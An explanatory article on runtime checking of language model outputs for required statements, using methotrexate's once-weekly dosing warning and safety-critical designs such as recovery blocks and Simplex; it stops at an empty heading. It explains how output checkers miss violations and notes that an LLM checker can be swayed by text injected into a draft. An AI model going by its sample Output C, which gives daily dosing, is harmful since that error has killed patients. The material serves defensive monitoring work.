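# Runtime verification of language model outputs against required content

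## What is checked, when, and against what?

In runtime verification of language model outputs, a separate program called the *checker* examines each text a language model writes while the system is in use. It examines the finished or partial output and reports whether it meets stated requirements. Most familiar checks look for things a text should not contain, but some texts must also include specific information. An answer about a dangerous medicine may need a dosing warning, and a clinical note written from a recorded consultation needs to include the patient's allergy. A *required statement* is a statement that an output must contain, either always or under stated conditions. A *trigger* is the condition that makes the statement required.

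Instructing a model without checking its output is an alternative to runtime verification, but the model may miss some instructions when given several. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 benchmark on which the share of instructions that models followed fell from above 0.9 with one instruction to below 0.6 with six. Newer models may well do better, but prompting alone still leaves no record of which rules the answer met and which it broke.

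### One output, a set of tests, or every possible output

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines runtime verification as the study and use of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. A run is what the system does on one occasion. For a language model that answers questions, a run is one request *x* and the output *y* the model wrote for it.

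Let *P* be the set of all acceptable pairs of request and output. Runtime verification checks whether one pair (*x*, *y*) belongs to *P*. Model checking, an automatic form of proof, tries to prove that every pair the system could ever produce belongs to *P*, which is far harder and requires a model of the whole system. A runtime checker can treat the language model as a black box because it examines only the output.

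Testing is closer to runtime verification than proof is. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a report from a European research network, notes that both check behaviour, but testers create the cases to check, whereas a runtime checker monitors events as they happen. If developers ask an assistant 500 questions about a medicine before launch and find the warning in 495 answers, they know roughly how often the assistant includes it, but not whether the answer now being sent to a patient does.

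A proof would establish in advance that a model's outputs will contain the required content, but current methods fall short of this. The method in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) fixes a single input, caps the length of the output and follows only the most likely tokens (the word pieces that a model writes one after another). Its result therefore doesn't cover a patient who phrases the question differently. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls static verification of whole systems that contain a language model currently impractical, and treats runtime verification as a complement to static verification, not a substitute.

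Runtime verification gives precise information about the execution it observes but none about executions that nobody observed, as Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues explain in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), which reviews 38 studies of systems that plan and act through language models, finds that runtime monitoring is the only approach with demonstrated use in production, and that its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. This limit is serious for a system that carries out long plans, but less so for an assistant that answers a question in a single text, because most of what needs checking falls within one step.

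### The example: methotrexate once a week

Methotrexate treats some cancers and, in low doses, autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. Most medicines people take at home are taken daily, but methotrexate for arthritis is taken weekly. The patient information in FDA's *Methotrexate tablets, for oral use*, the US label as revised in May 2026, tells people with rheumatoid arthritis to take their dose once a week, on the same day each week, and adds, "Do not take Methotrexate every day." The boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a US label, states that accidental once-daily use has resulted in death.

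The UK medicines regulator's *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (MHRA, 2020) gives the same advice and cites 11 UK reports of serious toxicity from accidental daily dosing between January 2006 and July 2020. The Sentinel Initiative's *FDA Labeling Change* describes a review of patient charts at one large US health provider, which found dosing at the wrong frequency in 0.4% of cases. Professionals also make this mistake. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *GPhC writes to pharmacy teams after methotrexate dispensed* concerns a case in which the medicine was dispensed with an instruction to take it once daily.

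For example, a user might ask a medicines assistant how to take methotrexate tablets for rheumatoid arthritis. The required statement is: *Take methotrexate once a week. Do not take it every day.* Here are three answers the model might write.

- **Output A:** "Take your methotrexate once a week, on the same day each week, and never every day. Take folic acid daily if your doctor has told you to."
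- **Output B:** "Take methotrexate exactly as your doctor prescribed. You will need regular blood tests. Tell your doctor straight away about a new fever or easy bruising."
- **Output C:** "Take your methotrexate once a day, at the same time each day, and take folic acid as your doctor has told you."

Output A meets the requirement. Output B is an *omission* because it does not state the required fact. Output C is a *distortion* because it states the fact but changes its meaning.

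The record of harm counts against relying on "as prescribed" in Output B to ensure that patients take the tablets weekly. According to the FDA label, deaths from medication errors occurred most commonly in patients who took methotrexate daily although their prescription was for weekly doses.

The condition that triggers a check matters as much as the statement the check requires. One lymphoma regimen on the US methotrexate label is 2.5 mg two to four times a week, and the MHRA notes that some cancer regimens require daily doses. A checker that required the sentence about weekly dosing in every answer about methotrexate would give some cancer patients a wrong instruction.

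It is also not obvious what counts as having made the statement. Output A contains the word "daily" and is correct, because folic acid is a daily supplement for these patients. If an answer says only "7.5 mg a week", which is three 2.5 mg tablets, a reader could reasonably take them on three different days. FDA wants patients to hear that the weekly amount is a single dose, and the European review behind the British advice found that instructions on dividing the weekly dose had caused confusion. Bartocci and colleagues distinguish a property, the set of acceptable behaviours, from a specification, the text that describes it, and warn that a specification in English may leave the property unclear. Somebody has to decide whether "7.5 mg a week" is acceptable before any program can check for it.

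### The path from request to release

When a request comes in, the system works out which triggers apply. For example, a request that mentions both "methotrexate" and "rheumatoid arthritis" triggers the requirement for a statement about weekly dosing. The model then writes a draft, which the system holds back from the user. The checker receives the request, the draft and the requirements, and returns a verdict on each requirement. If the draft meets all of them, the system releases it.

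If the weekly statement is missing or wrong, the system attempts a repair. It may insert an approved sentence or ask the model for a new draft, pointing out the fault. The repaired text goes back through the checker, since inserting "once a week" doesn't help if "once a day" remains elsewhere in the text. If repair fails, for example after two attempts, the system uses a *fallback*, a safe output or action that it keeps ready. This might be a short text on weekly dosing that a pharmacist has approved, or a transfer of the conversation to a pharmacist. Only the check is runtime verification in Leucker and Schallhart's sense, and repair and fallback build on it. Engineers of safety-critical software developed similar arrangements long before language models existed.

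The verifier that Pitis and colleagues built answers YES, NO or N/A to each criterion, and they point out that N/A covers two situations. The rule may not apply, as when the user asks how to store the tablets. Or the rule may apply, but the text doesn't give the checker enough information to tell, as when a user asks how to take methotrexate without mentioning what it is for. The system can move on in the first case, but it should ask the user or escalate in the second.

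The timing of the check also depends on the requirement. Many assistants show their text word by word as the model produces it. If certain content must never appear, a checker can report a violation as soon as it does. For required content, Leucker and Schallhart's work on unfinished runs is relevant. They argue that a checker of such runs needs a third verdict, inconclusive, besides true and false. A property of the form "eventually *p*" is true once *p* has occurred and inconclusive until then, as long as the run continues. If an answer must mention weekly dosing, a checker can't report the omission as a fault until the model stops, and by then a user who was reading along has read the whole text.

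In text, a later sentence can undo an earlier one, which "eventually *p*" does not capture. For example, an answer may state the weekly rule correctly in its first line and then suggest taking a tablet with breakfast each morning. For both reasons, the natural time to check an answer is after generation ends and before the answer is released.

The user has to wait for the check, though perhaps not for long. Pitis and colleagues report that their larger verifier, a four-billion-parameter model, tested 1,000 criteria against about 4,000 tokens of context in 1.81 seconds on one data-centre graphics processor. They say a language model takes 2 to 20 seconds to write a turn. The same checker can run over stored conversations afterwards to measure how often the assistant fails, but that is too late to help the person who received the answer.

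### Forbidden, unsupported and missing content

People use words like "guardrail" and "fact-checking" loosely enough that three separate tasks run together.

One is the search for forbidden content. Pitis and colleagues describe a family of safety classifiers, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, that check a text against a predefined list of 6 to 14 categories of harm. Output B contains nothing that would fall under such categories.

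The support check, often called a faithfulness check, tests whether a source backs up what the text says. With the US label as the source, Output C fails. Output B passes because the label contains everything in it: the advice to follow the prescription, the blood tests, the fever and the bruising.

Output B fails the remaining check, which is for required content. One text *entails* another when the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. A support check tests whether the source entails each claim in the output, so it never examines a claim that the output does not make. A check for required content tests whether the output entails each required statement. An empty page contains nothing forbidden and nothing unsupported, so it passes both of the other checks.

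Deployed systems show the same gap, sometimes by design. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the full instructions for an LLM judge, a language model prompted to assess another text, that its authors used in production to check the faithfulness of clinical notes. The instructions required the judge not to count it as a mistake when a note left out something said in the consultation. This is defensible, because a note is supposed to be shorter than the conversation, and a judge that flagged every absent detail would flag every note. But a note can then omit the patient's allergy and still pass, even when the judge follows its instructions correctly.

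Some evaluators now score hallucination and omission separately. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of mental health chatbots, the baseline judge gives each reply one score from 1 to 10 for hallucination (invented or unfounded content) and another for omission. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) measures the share of relevant facts that an output includes. Such scores are more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether to release an answer, because an answer that includes nine of ten relevant facts scores 90% even if the missing fact is that the medicine is taken weekly.

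### Where the requirement comes from

The weekly statement is fixed in advance, so somebody can write it down before the first user arrives, have a pharmacist review it, and collect examples of texts that do and do not contain it. Legal disclosures are usually fixed in advance too. These requirements may still need updating. The Sentinel Initiative records that FDA's 2019 revision of the methotrexate label removed an option to take the medicine every 12 hours for three days each week. A model trained on older labels could still reproduce that schedule, and a checker with an outdated requirement could let it through.

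Other requirements depend on a particular source. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy during a consultation, the note must include it. The rule "state all allergies" can be written in advance, but the specific allergies are found only in the transcript.

A single answer may need both fixed content and facts specific to the patient. The MHRA asks prescribers to agree with the patient on a day of the week for methotrexate and to write that day out in full on the prescription. The weekly schedule is a fixed requirement, but an assistant would have to take the patient's day, such as Monday, from their prescription.

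Source-dependent requirements are harder to check because the checker must first establish what the source says and which parts of it matter. An error at this stage produces a wrong requirement, which the program may then enforce correctly. The requirement must also specify how much detail the output has to keep. The scoring guide in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) counts "antibiotic given" as an omission when the source has "ceftriaxone 1 g q24h" (one gram of a named antibiotic every 24 hours). The shorter phrase is true and supported by the source, but it leaves out the drug's name, dose and frequency.

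### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

A checker can miss a faulty answer or flag an acceptable one, and each kind of error needs its own measure. In a hypothetical example, experts read 1,000 answers about methotrexate for arthritis and find that 100 omit or distort the statement that the drug is taken weekly. The checker then examines the same answers without seeing the experts' labels.

| | Checker flags the output | Checker passes the output | Total |
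|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct outputs | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The *detection rate*, or true positive rate, is the share of faulty outputs that the checker flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate*, or false positive rate, is the share of correct outputs that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Judging a checker requires both rates, because one that flags everything has a detection rate of 100% and one that flags nothing has no false alarms. The 20 faulty outputs that the checker misses go to patients. The 45 correct outputs that it flags go to repair or fallback, which takes time and makes the responses somewhat less useful.

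Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute for the two rates. The checker in the table is 93.5% accurate, but one that passed every output would still be 90% accurate. Pitis and colleagues finetuned small, four-billion-parameter verifiers and tested them on 417 criteria from 50 real calls about insurance benefits. The verifiers were 83–87% accurate, yet they marked 19–26% of the actual violations as satisfied, usually with high confidence. Their detection rate was therefore at most 74–81%, and lower if they also marked some violations N/A.

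A checker can also miss errors that its requirements don't cover. *RvLLM* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) checked model answers against rules experts had written. The checker caught nearly all the wrong answers to 100 questions about which of two numbers is larger. On algebraic inequalities, where the rules were incomplete, it caught 52.2% of the wrong solutions.

A single detection rate can also hide which faults get through. Suppose the 100 faulty answers in the table are 40 distortions and 60 omissions. A checker that catches every distortion and 40 of the omissions detects 80% of the faulty answers but misses a third of the omissions.

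## How do output checkers work in safety-critical software?

Engineers run trains, reactors and aircraft with software they cannot prove free of faults. They often add a second program that can reject the first one's results. The main designs differ in what the second program examines and what happens after a rejection.

### Recovery blocks and the acceptance test

Brian Randell, a computer scientist at Newcastle University, introduced the *recovery block* in 1975 in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (reprinted as Randell, 1978). He set out to handle errors caused by design faults left in the software, not only occasional hardware failures. A spare computer doesn't help with a design fault, because it runs the same program and produces the same error.

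The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. One part of it is a catalogue of techniques, in which IEC (2000) describes the recovery block in these steps:

1. Programmers write several sections of code for the same job, often independently of one another.
2. The program runs the preferred section, called the primary.
3. An *acceptance test* examines the result. If the result passes, the rest of the system receives it.
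4. If the result fails, the program undoes any side effects of the primary, runs the first alternative and applies the test again.

Further alternatives can follow. If none of them passes, the program reports an error.

An assistant that drafts an answer about methotrexate, checks it and drafts again works in nearly the same way, except that both drafts come from the same model. The IEC catalogue lists re-running the same code separately, as retry, and notes that it is used against communication faults, where a lost message may well arrive the second time. A conventional program with a design fault would repeat its mistake. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a second draft may differ from the first, but redrafting doesn't supply facts about weekly dosing that the model never learned. Text that a pharmacist has written in advance is much closer to a true alternative.

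The fourth step, undoing side effects, is easy if nobody has seen the draft. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, recall the domino effect, which the 1975 paper named. When several processes interact and recover without coordination, one error can leave them all unable to recover. A draft the system holds back can't cause this. But deleting the draft doesn't undo its effects once the assistant has sent the text to a patient or passed it to another program that orders tablets.

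Shrivastava and Akinpelu point out in *Fault-Tolerant Sequential Programming Using Recovery Blocks* that when some alternatives offer a reduced service, the acceptance test can be no stricter than the weakest of them can pass. Suppose a full answer should cover weekly dosing, folic acid and blood tests, while the last alternative is a two-sentence text on weekly dosing. A test that requires all three topics would reject that text, but one that requires only weekly dosing would accept a full answer that omits the other two. They solve this by applying the weaker test to every alternative and putting a stronger test inside the primary, which counts as failed if it doesn't pass.

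The computer scientist Avižienis notes that someone has to write an acceptance test for each particular service. He contrasts this with N-version software, which runs several different programs for the same job and applies a general rule to check whether their outputs agree. For text, this check would miss the absence of the weekly statement if all three drafts left it out, though nobody would have to define what counts as the statement. The IEC also warns that such diversity does not prevent errors in interpreting the specification.

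### Safety bags and doer/checker pairs

The *safety bag* in the IEC catalogue is an external monitor that runs on its own computer and follows a different specification from the main program's. It watches the main computer continuously, checking only that it performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". If the main computer approaches a hazardous state, either the bag or the main computer has to return the system to a safe one. In a railway signal box, for example, the bag would need to check that two trains never have clear signals for the same stretch of track, but not which platform the next train should use. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) is a later, technically revised edition of the catalogue.

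Limiting the bag to safety keeps its specification short but makes the design an awkward fit for required statements. A bag that only vetoed dangerous advice would release Output B, which leaves out weekly dosing. For the bag to block it, the specification would have to list a missing weekly dosing statement as a hazard.

Vehicle engineers call a similar pair *doer/checker*. The doer, for instance the planner of an automated car, computes a path. The checker tests whether the path avoids obstacles and stays within the limits of the brakes and tyres. If it does not, the checker blocks the command and stops the car. The design is attractive largely because it saves money. The most expensive safety engineering can go into the small checker, and a fault in the doer then ends the journey instead of killing someone. This works only if the checker catches every dangerous command and somebody notices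 when it breaks, since a car whose checker has failed silently keeps driving with its commands unchecked.

### Simplex, and run-time assurance for aircraft

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts of the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. A high-performance controller without safety guarantees normally runs the system, while a simple safe controller stands by. A monitor switches between them and can return control to the high-performance controller once the danger has passed.

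The monitor has to check whether the safe controller could still recover from the current state. Nesti and colleagues work with a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor balances upright on a rotating arm. A simple controller can catch the pole at a small tilt but not at a large one. They mathematically estimate the set of states from which it can recover, and the monitor has to switch to this controller before the pole leaves that set. A monitor that waited until the pole had fallen would never raise a false alarm, but it would act too late to be useful. For a text, the equivalent boundary is the moment of release.

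ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, applies the same idea to aircraft under the name *run-time assurance*. A complex function that is too hard to verify by the usual methods flies the aircraft. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's state with set limits, such as a minimum height or the edge of the permitted airspace. When the aircraft is about to cross a limit, a switch gives control to a recovery function. Developers have to show that the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions are as dependable as the hazard demands, but they don't have to show this for the complex function. Because an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, the recovery may be a climb, a turn or a landing, and the monitor has to leave enough time for it.

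| Design | What is checked | Who decides | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery block | The result of a computation | An acceptance test written for that service | The program undoes side effects and runs the next alternative |
| Safety bag | The actions and state of the main computer | A separate computer with its own specification | The system returns to a safe state |
| Doer/checker | Each proposed command | The checker | The checker blocks the command and stops the vehicle |
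| Simplex | Whether the safe controller could still recover | The monitor | The safe controller takes over |
| ASTM F3269 | The aircraft's state against set limits | The monitor, acting through a switch | A recovery function flies the aircraft |

### What a monitor may take from a learned component

Nesti and colleagues apply Simplex to neural networks. Their design splits one computer chip into two isolated domains. The neural network runs under Linux in a domain that the designers treat as untrustworthy. The monitor and the safe controller run in the other domain, which also handles the sensors and motors, so the network's commands can reach the motors only through that domain. The safe controller also takes over if the network's command arrives too late, because neural networks on ordinary hardware take unpredictable amounts of time to run.

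The traditional approach is to isolate the checker. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) note that certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using information from unverifiable machine-learning components, and they ask when an exception would do no harm. They start from Perception Simplex, an earlier design for automated cars in which a learned system drives while a simple geometric program looks for obstacles in laser measurements. The program is certain to detect any obstacle at distance *x* that is at least *kx* + *b* high, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program. This bound yields a speed below which the car can always stop in time. If the learned system misses a critical obstacle, the safety layer stops the car. But the geometric program has no information about lanes, so the safety layer also stops the car for harmless objects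 in the next lane.

In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer may use the learned system's estimate of where the lanes are. Bansal and colleagues check whether this is acceptable by drawing the software as a graph and tracing how a fault could spread. Lane detection and the learned obstacle detector don't use each other's outputs, so if only the obstacle detector fails, the safety layer still has correct lanes and stops the car, and the safety guarantee holds. But if the safety layer also relied on the step that prepares data for the obstacle detector, a single fault in that step could make both the detector and the safety layer miss an obstacle. They prove that this dependence breaks the guarantee, and they prohibit it. They also exclude outputs computed from the obstacle detector's results, because these would create a loop that their model doesn't cover.

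The exception has a price when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane fault reaches the driving plan, *f*₂ the chance that an obstacle fault does, and *f*₃ the chance that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. The car then fails with probability

- *f*₁ under Perception Simplex,
- *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ under Synergistic Simplex,
- *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ without any safety layer.

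With invented values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, these come to 20%, 40% and 60%. Bansal and colleagues exclude the double fault from the guarantee of both designs, since a car with wrong lane information is dangerous anyway. That definition is fair, but their notion of independence is weak because both functions read the same sensor data, and bad data could cause exactly this double fault. They assume that the sensors work.

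In simulator tests of the design, with ten runs per configuration, the learned system was made to miss a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed in every run with the learned system alone and stopped in every run with either Simplex design. When the obstacle was in the next lane, no configuration led to a crash, but the car finished its route in one run out of ten under Perception Simplex and in seven under Synergistic Simplex.

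When the learned planner proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer also sends back the constraints that the action violates and requests a new proposal. If the new proposal fails the check as well, the safety layer applies its own safe action. In a separate simulation with 39 runs, this procedure let the car finish 29 routes.

A text system that drafts, checks, repairs, checks again and falls back follows the same procedure, so the safety proof is directly relevant to it. The procedure can end only with a first proposal that passed, a revised proposal that passed, or the safe action. All three are safe if every proposal that passes the check is in fact safe and a safe action is available in every state the system reaches. False alarms make the car slower but do not affect the proof.

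Semantic checks of text generally don't satisfy the first assumption, because they miss some real violations, as Pitis and colleagues' verifiers did. The procedure still helps with such a checker, but the theorem no longer applies.

### Checking a result without recomputing it

How can a checker be simpler than the program it checks and still be reliable? Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan gave computer science a precise account of this in 1989. Let *P* be a program that is supposed to compute a function *f*. A *program checker* receives an input *x*, the output *P*(*x*) and a number *k* that sets the desired confidence. It may also run *P* on other inputs. It must satisfy two conditions:

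- If *P* is correct on all inputs, the checker accepts with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.
- If *P*(*x*) is wrong, the checker rejects with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

If *P* is right about *x* but wrong elsewhere, either verdict is allowed. Blum and Kannan also required the checker's running time, excluding its calls to *P*, to grow more slowly than *P*'s. This stops a programmer from writing a second copy of *P* and calling it a checker.

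The probabilities come from the checker's own random choices, so they hold for every input. A detection rate measured on sample texts gives much weaker assurance because it is an average, and the checker may still miss a particular phrasing every time.

The classic example is a test by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds for programs that multiply two *n* × *n* matrices (square grids of numbers), *A* and *B*, and return *C*. The checker draws a random vector *r* whose *n* entries are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It computes *Br*, *A*(*Br*) and *Cr*, and accepts *C* if *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*. These three matrix-vector products take 3*n*² multiplications, while multiplying *A* and *B* by the schoolbook method takes *n*³.

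A correct *C* always passes. If *C* is wrong, the difference *D* = *AB* − *C* has a non-zero entry *d* in some row *i* and column *j*. Entry *i* of *Dr* equals *d* times *r*ⱼ plus a sum that does not involve *r*ⱼ, so it can be zero for at most one of the two values of *r*ⱼ. A wrong *C* therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and passes all of *k* rounds with fresh random vectors with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ.

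Suppose a program multiplies *A*, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by *B*, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and returns *C*, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last entry should be 50. With *r* = (1, 0), *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* are both (19, 43), so the check misses the error. With *r* = (1, 1), *A*(*Br*) is (41, 93) but *Cr* is (41, 94), so the check catches it. Of the four possible vectors of 0s and 1s, the two that end in 1 expose the error.

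Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows each by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. Twenty rounds of the test take 60 million, and the probability that a wrong product passes all of them is below one in a million. Asking an LLM judge the same question twenty times gives no such bound, because the judge can misread the same sentence the same way each time.

### The sorted list that lost an element

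A checker for a sorting program needs the input as well as the output. Suppose the program receives the list 7, 3, 9, 3 and returns 3, 7, 9. A checker that uses only the output compares each number with the next, finds them in order and accepts the list, even though one of the 3s is missing. It would also accept an empty list. Checking that the output is as long as the input would catch both errors, but it would still accept 3, 7, 9, 9, where a 9 has replaced one of the 3s.

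A sorting program's output is correct if it is in order and contains each element of the input the same number of times. To check the second condition, a checker can keep a count for each distinct element, adding one when it appears in the input and subtracting one when it appears in the output. The condition holds if every count ends at zero. This takes about 2*n* steps for a list of *n* elements, fewer than sorting a long list, but the checker needs the input.

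A *certifying algorithm* makes checking easier still by returning, along with its output, a witness that a simple checker can use to confirm that the output is correct. For example, a program sorting the list 7, 3, 9, 3 could return 3, 3, 7, 9 together with each number's original position: 2, 4, 1, 3. The checker looks up each position in the original list, compares the numbers and marks the position as used. If an element is missing from the output, a position stays unmarked.

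A checker can't tell from a fluent clinical note alone that it omits a penicillin allergy the patient mentioned, just as it can't tell from the list 3, 7, 9 alone that a second 3 is missing. A model can also supply a kind of witness by quoting the sentence of its draft that contains the required statement. A few lines of code can confirm that the sentence is in the draft, but not that it has the required meaning or that no other sentence contradicts it.

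### What makes a checker worth trusting, and how free text strains it

These designs and examples yield five conditions. The checker should be simpler than what it checks, have its own access to the input, check everything before it reaches the outside world, and finish in time, and the system needs a safe state for the cases the checker rejects. All five assume that somebody has exactly defined the property being checked. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large learned models, and they want independent checks of those models' outputs wherever correctness can be formally specified. Sorted output can be specified this way, as "in order, with the same elements", but "tells the patient to take methotrexate weekly" is not a formal specification because no list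 covers all the ways of saying it.

A small checker has less room for faults, and its developers can review it line by line. For text, though, simple checks can be inaccurate. A search for the words "once a week" accepts "Take it once a week or, if you prefer, once a day." A language model may catch that sentence, but nobody can analyse a language model line by line, so its developers have to rely on tests. According to the IEC catalogue, to trust a component on its record alone, engineers need 300 runs without a failure for 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 100. For 99.9% confidence that it fails less than once in 100,000, they need 690,000. To meet the first target for detecting faulty texts, a checker would have to catch 300 of them without a miss. The catalogue also requires the record to match a known pattern of use, so the texts used to test a checker of patient answers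 must contain faults like those the checked model really produces.

The methotrexate assistant's checker needs the patient's question along with the draft, which is easy to arrange. Without the question, it can't determine whether the patient has arthritis or lymphoma. For a clinical note, the input is the transcript of the whole consultation. Giving the checker the summary from which the model wrote the note would take less compute, but if the summary omits an allergy, the note and the check will both miss it. Bansal and colleagues prohibit this arrangement, in which the safety layer depends on a step that also feeds the component it guards.

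Whether a checker can be bypassed depends partly on how the system routes its output. Since the early 1970s, computer security has required that access control mechanisms always be invoked and be tamperproof. A gateway that holds every draft until the checker gives its verdict meets the first requirement, provided that developers don't add a second route, for instance by streaming words to the screen to make the assistant feel faster. Tampering is harder to rule out when the checker is itself a language model, because it reads the draft as part of its own instructions. A sentence copied into the draft from a web page could therefore influence the verdict.

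Deadlines are looser for text than for cars, but a text system still needs a rule for when a check runs out of time. If the system releases the draft anyway, drafts will go out unchecked when it is busiest. Nesti and colleagues treat a late answer as a failed one, and a text system can do the same.

The safe state is the hardest condition to carry over to text systems. In the IEC catalogue, if a system has a safe state, several versions of its program must agree completely, and any disagreement sends the system to that state. If it has no safe state, the catalogue's options are majority votes, middle values or temporarily frozen outputs. A text system can always say nothing, but that may not be safe, because someone who asks whether to take another methotrexate tablet tonight and gets no answer still has to decide, and may decide wrongly.

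A fallback is better than silence only if it suits the request. A transfer to a pharmacist, for example, is of little use at night if nobody is on duty. The second assumption in Bansal and colleagues' proof is that a safe action is available in every state. For language model outputs, this means that every request that triggers a requirement needs a suitable fallback.

### ADMITBench: turning advice into a record

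A checker can avoid having to interpret free text if the model fills in a form instead. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with language models that advise chemical plant operators. Its evaluator judges a structured record of the proposed action, with fields for the diagnosis, the evidence, the system's authority and the plan for recovering if the action goes wrong. A correct diagnosis isn't enough, because a model can identify a cooling fault and still recommend a step that breaks the plant's procedure.

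The record must pass five gates: it must be complete, rest on valid evidence, address the actual hazard, propose an action the rules permit, and lead to acceptable physical consequences. The gates use fixed rules and consequence models of the plant, not a language model, to judge the record. A record that fails any gate receives no score.

Misra and colleagues count "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions, so the permitted answers include the safe state, and a model can pass by choosing it. In one test case, on a distillation column, the system lacks the authority to intervene, and the only right answer is to hand the decision to a person.

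ADMITBench cites Simplex as a precedent but says it does not offer Simplex's guarantees. It evaluates advice offline and does not switch a running plant to a safe controller. The August 2026 release covers two plant profiles from the same project and reports no results for any model. The benchmark's verdicts are repeatable, but the paper warns that an incomplete procedure or a wrong safety limit in the profile can make them misleading.

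Required statements pose a further difficulty because the rules check the record, not the prose that a patient reads. An assistant could enter "weekly" in the dosing field of a form and write "once a day" in the answer below it, and a checker that examined only the form would accept both.

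## How can a required statement be written as a rule that a program can check?

Before a program can enforce a requirement on prose, someone has to decide which texts satisfy it and when it applies. Laws that require chatbots to make certain statements specify only part of this, so whoever writes the rule has to decide the rest.

### What legal requirements fix and what they leave open

New York law requires operators of AI companions, chatbots designed to keep up a personal relationship with a user, to notify users that they are not communicating with a human (New York State Senate, *Section 1702 Notifications*, 2025). The notice must be "clear and conspicuous" and appear at the beginning of an interaction and at least every three hours during it. The law specifies the notice's meaning and timing but not its wording, so "You are not talking to a human" and "This is a computer program, not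 a person" would both do.

Even the timing needs interpretation, because the law adds that the opening notice "need not exceed once per day". Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* tells operators to notify users at the start of each interaction. JD Supra's *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* says one notice per day is enough, apart from the three-hour reminders. If someone chats for ten minutes in the morning and ten in the evening, the first reading requires two notices and the second requires one. A program has to follow one reading, and notifying the user at the start of every interaction is safer because the law permits extra notices.

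A rule written from a summary of a law may check for the wrong content. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* describes the New York notice as stating that the AI is a computer program unable to feel human emotions. Section 1702 does not require this statement, so a checker built on the summary would reject notices that comply with the section.

California's SB 243 requires the operator of a companion chatbot to disclose that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it is human (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). A program cannot easily evaluate that condition, but it does not have to if the operator always shows the notice.

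For users the operator knows to be minors, SB 243 also requires a reminder at least every three hours, which a program can check. SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026 and reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), replaces this rule with a required notice "reinforced periodically during extended interactions". National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* reports that the new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. A program can't check "periodically" until the operator chooses an interval. Three hours would be a poor choice because the same act limits a child's continuous session to one hour by default, so the reminder would normally never appear.

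Both states also require a referral to crisis services when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. New York's law (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*) gives the 988 hotline as an example of a suitable service. The operator has to detect such messages however the user words them.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires a disclosure similar to the California notice. People who interact directly with an AI system must be told that they are doing so, no later than the first interaction, unless it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person.

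The UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), by contrast, prescribes some risk warnings word for word. Its standard warning for contracts for difference, which are leveraged bets on price movements, has a blank where each firm enters the percentage of its retail accounts that lose money.

| Requirement | What is fixed | When it is due | How it must appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion notice | Meaning: the user is not communicating with a human | At the start and every three hours | Clear and conspicuous |
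| California companion notice | Meaning: the chatbot is artificially generated and not human | When a reasonable person would be misled | Clear and conspicuous |
| Crisis referral in both states | Kind of content: a referral to crisis services | When the user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | No standard given |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Meaning: the person is interacting with an AI system | By the first interaction, unless obvious | Clear and distinguishable |
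| FCA warning on high-risk investments | Exact words | In promotions of those investments to consumers | Prominent |

A program can check some signs of "clear and conspicuous", such as the size of the type or whether the notice sits inside a collapsed menu, but whether those signs make the notice conspicuous is a legal judgement. The New York duty also falls on the operator, and section 1702 does not limit the notice to the chatbot's own replies. If the app shows the notice as a banner, the program should check the log of what the app displayed.

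Turning such laws into rules has little precedent. *SoK* classified 121 works on fact-checking and information integrity and found none that directly applies a formal method to a regulatory duty.

### Four ways to write the methotrexate rule

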